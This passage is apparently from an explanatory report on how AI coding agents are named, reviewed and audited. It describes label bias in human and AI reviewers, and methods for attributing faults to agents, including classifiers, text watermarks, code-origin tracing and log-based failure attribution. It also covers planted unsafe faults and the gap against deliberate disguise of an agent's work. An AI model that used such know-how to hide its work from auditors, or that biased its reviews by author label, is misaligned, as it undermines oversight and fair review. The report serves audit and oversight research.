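The difficulty of the defect also made a large difference. Participants fixed 75% in the billing task but only 8% in the hardest task. Self-rated beginners in Python fixed 17%, while advanced programmers fixed 57%. These gaps are much larger than the one Wiles and colleagues found between labels. Although the studies measured different things, the choice of reviewer and tests probably matters more than what the company calls the agent.

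#### A possible advantage of a familiar name

Dissanayake and colleagues didn't vary the agent's name, but one of their findings could support stable names. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a task in which the agent had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second group had only six people, so the result is tentative, but it suggests that seeing an agent fail makes people more careful for only a short time.

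A stable name might extend this caution. If Ruth's reviewer remembered that `refund-worker` got the rounding wrong last month, seeing that name on a new pull request could prompt a second look, which an unfamiliar session identifier wouldn't. But a reviewer who remembered a worker's long run of successes might check its code less carefully, and that record would be a poor guide if the worker's model had changed. A short warning that the project has had rounding errors would give the reviewer the useful part of that history, whichever worker wrote the code.

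### Labels and AI reviewers

Since agents do much of the recorded reviewing, their reactions to labels matter as well. The best evidence concerns scientific papers. Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers*, took 150 submissions to a machine learning conference and changed only the statement of how the authors had used AI. Six AI models then rated the papers on a scale from 0 to 10:

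- Statements that AI had helped with writing, code or research made no significant difference to any model's ratings.
- A statement that an AI agent had planned and run the experiments significantly lowered the ratings from three of the six.
- A statement that AI had done everything lowered the ratings from all six, by between 0.2 and 4.1 points.

The product's name sometimes seemed to matter too. One model, Jev, lowered its expected rating by 0.44 points when the statement mentioned an unnamed AI agent, by 0.73 when it named ChatGPT and by 0.32 when it named Claude.

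AI code reviewers may behave differently, especially since they can run tests. Leysen and colleagues also tested the models only at low reasoning effort. They used only one wording for each level of AI use, so the models could have been reacting to other details of the statement.

They suggest that a conference can require authors to disclose AI use without showing the disclosure to the AI reviewer. This would work just as well for code. The ticket company could keep each agent's identifier in its records but leave it out of the review agent's prompt. It could also hide personal names and titles from human reviewers. Butler and colleagues ask a related question about which details of an author a review tool should display.

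Hiding all names and labels would cause problems, because Ruth's reviewer needs to know who can explain the change and may want to check for mistakes that a particular model often makes. A sensible compromise would be to show the human owner, state that an agent wrote the code, and put the agent's identifier one click away. The reviewer could then assess the code without having to form an opinion of Oscar, and an auditor could still identify the agent.

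### The experiment nobody seems to have run

No published experiment appears to compare named and unnamed coding agents, working alone or together. The existing studies tested the effects of employee status on reviews of documents, of AI use and seniority on reviews of code, and of AI teammates in imagined bank loans. Each leaves out something that the argument about Oscar depends on.

A direct test could give reviewers the same pull requests, with the same hidden defects, under four labels:

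| Label | What it adds |
|---|---|
| `agent-7f3a` | A unique identifier |
| `refund-worker-3` | A role |
| Oscar | A personal name |
| Oscar from Payments, on the organisation chart | Employee status |

Every version would state that an AI agent wrote the code and name the same human owner. Comparing the second and third labels would then show the effect of replacing a role with a personal name, and comparing the third and fourth would show the effect of employee status. The main outcome should be the number of defects reviewers find, because their ratings and confidence can change even when that number doesn't.

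The test would need to be large. If reviewers normally find 39% of defects, as in Dissanayake and colleagues' study, an employee-like label that cut this to 33% would cause roughly the same proportional drop as in Wiles and colleagues' subgroup. Detecting that drop with the same statistical power and false-positive rate as in the comparison of toast with shadow would take about 1,000 reviews per label, or about 2,000 in total for two labels, if each review covered one defect and the reviews were independent. Butler and colleagues collected 1,788 reviews from one company in four weeks, so a large employer could run a test of this size.

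A second experiment would have to test auditing itself. Engineers who hadn't worked on a project could receive a defect and a set of records that used either personal names or plain identifiers for the agents, then try to establish which agent caused the defect and on whose instructions. Personal names might be easier to remember and discuss, which could save time in an investigation with twenty agents. They might also lead engineers to stop once they had the name of an agent, without finding out who instructed it. Both are guesses, and an experiment would need to measure how often the engineers reached the right explanation as well as how quickly they finished.

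## Identifying an agent when labels are missing

Required naming would matter less if an auditor could determine afterwards which agent did the work. Suppose the engineer investigating Ruth's refunds finds no agent credits, session links or separate accounts, only commits under Ruth's name. Researchers have tried several ways to identify the agent in such cases, but most need records that already distinguish the agents. A classifier that reads pull requests doesn't need such records, but it identifies only which product was used. If all four of Ruth's workers ran Claude Code, it couldn't distinguish them.

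| Method | What the auditor needs | What it can recover |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying pull requests | The pull request | The coding product |
| Marking text as an agent writes it | The text and every agent's key | Which agent wrote each passage |
| Tracing copied code | Each agent's old code, with dates, and a test for the fault | The agent and version where the fault began |
| Analysing a log | A log that labels the agents | The agent and step behind a failure |

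### Recognising the product from a pull request

Coding products leave different patterns in their pull requests. Copilot, for example, starts 97% of its pull requests with a commit called "Initial plan". In *Fingerprinting AI Coding Agents on GitHub*, Ghaleb (2026) trained a classifier to identify products from such patterns, using 33,580 pull requests from five products in the AIDev dataset. Ghaleb measured 53 features of each pull request, such as the length of its commit messages and the number of files it changed, and dropped 12 that largely duplicated others. Ghaleb trained the classifier on four-fifths of the pull requests and tested it on the rest, rotating the groups so that each pull request was tested once. The overall F1 score was 97.2%.

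When the classifier attributed a pull request to Claude Code, it was right 82% of the time, but it found only 57% of Claude Code's pull requests. Its F1 score for Claude Code alone, which combines these two rates (precision and recall), was only 0.67.

The overall score averages the five products' F1 scores. A weighted average counts each product in proportion to its number of pull requests, while a macro average counts all five equally. The difference is large here because Codex made 65% of the pull requests and Claude Code 1.4%. The table compares the January study with its successor from August, Ghaleb's (2026) *AgenTag*:

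| Product | Pull requests | F1, January | F1, AgenTag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 21,793 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Copilot | 4,967 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Devin | 4,822 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Cursor | 1,540 | 0.85 | 0.78 |
| Claude Code | 458 | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| **Weighted average** | | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| **Macro average** | | 0.89 | 0.84 |

If AgenTag's score for Claude Code fell to zero and its other scores stayed the same, its weighted average would drop by less than one point and its macro average by 11 points. Ghaleb describes the January results as macro averages, but the 97.2% figure matches the weighted average. The macro average of the five published scores is about 89%.

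AgenTag's test was harder, so its lower scores don't show that it is a worse classifier. Ghaleb first removed the text in which products identify themselves, such as co-author lines and session links. AgenTag then converts the title, description and commit messages into lists of numbers, adds the measured features, and learns to place pull requests from the same product close together. It assigns a new pull request to the nearest group, or labels it as from an unknown product if it is far from every group.

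Removing those markers also corrected a mistake about Codex, whose commit messages are unusually short. In January, Ghaleb had inferred that they were unusually detailed, because the share of messages with several lines was the best clue to Codex's work. Trailers had made some other products' messages look longer. Without them, the share of Devin's messages with several lines fell from 84% to 28%.

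AgenTag relies much more on how an agent describes a change than on the code itself. On a more balanced sample, it reached a weighted F1 of 0.89 using only descriptions and commit messages, compared with 0.59 using only code. An auditor who has only the faulty lines would learn little from AgenTag.

The results for Claude Code are the least reassuring, and they matter most for commits like Ruth's. AIDev could identify Claude Code's pull requests only by their credits, so every example had a co-author line. The data therefore leaves out the unlabelled pull requests, which are the ones an auditor would want a classifier for. Using text alone, AgenTag scored 0.72 on Claude Code with the markers left in and 0.45 without them. When Ghaleb trained it on earlier pull requests and tested it on later ones, the score without markers was 0.43. All the data predates August 2025, and the products have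 changed a good deal since.

A more promising use is finding undisclosed agent work. AgenTag separated agents' pull requests from people's with an F1 of 0.89 on a balanced sample. Ruth's company could use it to choose which commits to review more closely, but not to prove that a particular developer had used an agent.

Ruth's four workers all run the same product, so even a perfect product classifier could not tell them apart. Workers with different instructions might develop distinct habits, but neither study tested whether a classifier could distinguish two agents running the same product.

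### Marking text as an agent writes it

Implicit Execution Tracing, which Nian, Cao and colleagues (2026) describe in *When Only the Final Text Survives*, can separate agents that use the same model. It adds a faint statistical mark to each agent's text as the model generates it:

1. Each agent has its own key.
2. Whenever the model chooses a token (a word or part of one), the software slightly changes the probabilities of the possible choices. The key and the last few tokens determine the pattern of changes.
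3. Later, an auditor checks the text against every agent's key and scores how well each token fits each pattern.
4. The auditor looks for places where the best-fitting agent changes, and assigns the text between them to one agent.

One token is very weak evidence, so the auditor averages the scores over a window of *w* tokens. For agent *a*, starting at position *t*, the average is

*f*(*t*, *a*) = (1/*w*) × (*x*ₜ(*a*) + *x*ₜ₊₁(*a*) + … + *x*ₜ₊w₋₁(*a*))

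where *xⱼ*(*a*) is the score of token *j* for that agent. A longer window gives a steadier average but makes it harder to see exactly where one agent stopped and another started.

In conversations among four to six agents, the method assigned between 82% and 87% of tokens to the right agent. Language models using the text alone assigned at most 32% correctly. The marks did not significantly change the model's accuracy on two sets of arithmetic problems.

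Nian, Cao and colleagues tested the method on conversations and transcripts, not on code. Code may be harder to mark because its syntax often leaves only one sensible next token. The ticket company would also need to control how the model chooses tokens, which customers of a hosted coding product usually can't do.

The method also needs a registry that links each key to an agent, so the company would still have to identify its agents in advance. If the refund worker had no key when it wrote the code, the auditor couldn't add one afterwards. Keeping the identities in a registry instead of beside the text would help when someone had copied the text into an email or report without its log. For code in Git, a line in the commit message is much simpler.

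### Tracing copied code to its source

If the refund worker copied the faulty code from another agent, even an accurate label on the refund code won't identify where the mistake originated. Shared files can connect the two agents' sessions, but they don't show whether the code already contained the mistake when it was copied.

Yu and Cui (2026), in *Origin Attribution for Unsafe Behavior in Self-Evolving Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, tackled this by comparing what the code does. They set up teams of three to seven agents that revised their own programs and copied functions from one another. The programs decided how to handle incoming requests. Yu and Cui planted a change that let one type of request skip confirmation, and recorded where it started and which agents copied it. Without seeing those records, their method had to find the source:

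1. Take the agent with the known fault and find the first version of its program that has it.
2. Choose the three other agents whose code for that function is most similar. From each, take the most similar version and the first version with the fault.
3. Put each candidate's function into the faulty program and run it on a fixed set of inputs. Keep the candidates that leave the program's behaviour unchanged on every input.
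4. Select the earliest match, then repeat the search from that agent in case it copied the function too.

The third step helps distinguish copies from coincidental matches. Two workers might both round each ticket separately, but their functions could handle a cancelled order or missing price differently. If the first search finds no match, the investigator concludes that the fault arose in the agent where it was found.

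Yu and Cui's method found the exact agent and version, or correctly reported that there was no outside source, in 96.8% of 158 cases. A simpler method that tested every archived version but didn't repeat the search was right in 77.2%, because it often stopped at an agent that had only passed the code on. Choosing by text similarity was right in 20.9%. Yu and Cui then tested their method on new cases, and it was right in all 34 of the same kind and in 9 of 11 involving two other types of fault.

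The results were very different when Yu and Cui removed the source agent's archive in the 135 cases with an outside source. The method identified the wrong agent as the source in 128 of them and reported no outside source in the other seven. An auditor with incomplete archives could therefore get a precise but false answer.

The method can make up for missing records of who copied from whom, but only if the code is already dated and sorted by agent. If every commit is under Ruth's name, the company has one archive instead of four, and there are no agents to compare. The tests used planted faults, and nearly all involved the same task, so the method could be less accurate on ordinary software.

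### Finding the cause of a failure from a log

An auditor who has a log of the whole run can ask a model to find the cause of a failure. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the first benchmark for this task, Who&When, with 184 logs of failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. In each log, human annotators marked the responsible agent and its decisive error, which is the earliest mistake whose correction would have made the run succeed. The best accuracy in 2025 was 53.5% for naming the agent and 14.2% for finding the exact step.

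*CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) appears to have the highest recent scores on this benchmark. Its method works backwards from the final result. It links two steps if one agent assigned work to another, or if a distinctive number or phrase appears in both. A model then reads the linked steps in detail, with an outline of the rest, and chooses the decisive step. The method looks up the name of that step's agent in the log.

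With Claude Sonnet 5.5, CoLFA named the right agent in 69.6% of cases and the exact step in 46.2%. With GLM-5.3-Flash, it found the exact step in 46.7%. These results are much better than those from 2025, but the method still chooses the wrong step more than half the time. The model also had the correct answer to each task, which an auditor may not have.

Longer logs make it harder to identify the agent and the step. Luo and colleagues also tested CoLFA and eight other methods on 1,140 logs that averaged 156 steps, this time without the correct answers. No method found the exact step in more than 23.6% of the logs, or the agent in more than 54.2%.

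#### Why some scores are much higher

In *RecordRoute*, Duan, Li and colleagues (2026) report 85% accuracy in identifying the agent responsible for a failure and 88% in identifying the decisive step on a different benchmark, *Who&When Pro*. The benchmark's creators replayed the start of a successful run, inserted an error and let the run continue. According to *ReCast* (2026), they kept only the runs that then failed, so the cause of each failure is known. But planted errors may be easier to spot than natural ones. On natural failures from the benchmark in *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), RecordRoute found only 27% of the decisive steps.

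RecordRoute also found 87% of the planted errors when Duan and colleagues hid the words that carried the content. It may therefore detect patterns typical of inserted errors rather than check whether the work was right.

*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) found that always guessing the first or last step, whichever suits the benchmark, is also a strong strategy, because decisive errors aren't spread evenly through a run. When Duan and colleagues tested RecordRoute on agent systems it hadn't trained on, it found 49.0% of the decisive errors, compared with 49.4% for always choosing the last step.

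#### What happens without the names

Nian, Cao and colleagues tested three older methods on the Who&When logs. The methods named the right agent in 35% to 54% of cases when the logs included the agents' identifiers, and in 0% to 4% when they didn't. Part of this drop was inevitable, because a model can't return a name that isn't in the log.

The drop in accuracy at finding the step is more informative, since a model can point to a step without naming anyone. That accuracy fell from 13–26% to 3–10%. Labels seem to help a model follow who did what, although a generic label like `agent-3` would probably work as well as a name like Oscar. With marks in the text, the methods named the right agent in 22–24% of cases, which was much better than with neither labels nor marks but didn't fully make up for the missing labels.

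### If someone disguises an agent's work

Most of these tests involve ordinary loss or change, such as a missing credit or a function that another agent has rewritten. They don't show how the methods would perform against someone trying to mislead an auditor. Ghaleb raises this possibility but doesn't test it, and Nian, Cao and colleagues assume the agents cooperate. Yu and Cui used rewritten code, but nobody had rewritten it to defeat their method.

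These methods are therefore largely untested against deliberate disguise. An auditor could reasonably use them to decide where to look, but shouldn't accuse anyone based on a match alone. A credential that the company checked at the time would be better evidence.

### Why a complete log can leave the cause uncertain

An agent can pass on a mistake without having made it. *BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) gives the example of a team of agents looking for the two birthplaces of US presidents that are farthest apart. One agent's program correctly returned Braintree and Honolulu. A later agent misread this as Honolulu and Quincy, and the error went into the final answer. An auditor who looked only at which agent gave the final answer could blame the wrong one.

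BLADE therefore checks how each agent used the information it received. These checks made BLADE 2.4 to 3.4 points more accurate at finding the step across four sets of logs. Adding only a record of which step depended on which gave mixed results. It helps an auditor to know that the refund worker received the orchestrator's instructions, but the auditor also has to judge whether the worker followed them.

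People can disagree about which steps contributed to a failure even when they read the same log. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked three experts to mark every such step in 289 runs. The experts disagreed in up to about 60% of cases, partly because they had different ideas of how the agents should have done the task. An expert who expected a web search might count writing a program as the first mistake, while another would consider it a sensible start.

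In and colleagues argue that benchmarks with only one correct answer make models look worse than they are. When they asked models for several explanations of the same failure, the answers often matched those of different experts. This is a fair objection to scores like CoLFA's 46.7%, because some of the "wrong" steps may be defensible. But an auditor may then get several plausible culprits instead of one.

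Even if every agent were accurately named, the experts could easily disagree about which one to blame for Ruth's refunds. The orchestrator didn't mention rounding, the refund worker rounded each ticket, and the tests didn't catch it. Correcting any of these mistakes might have prevented the wrong refunds. Who&When treats the earliest such mistake as decisive, which would point to the orchestrator. But someone who thinks any competent worker should know to round the total once would blame the refund worker.

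The auditor could learn more by running the job again. She could add a rounding rule to the orchestrator's instructions, change nothing else and repeat the run several times, because the agents' behavior will vary. She could then restore the original instructions and add a test for an order with several tickets. If both changes prevent the error, the company can make both, even if no one agrees which agent was to blame.
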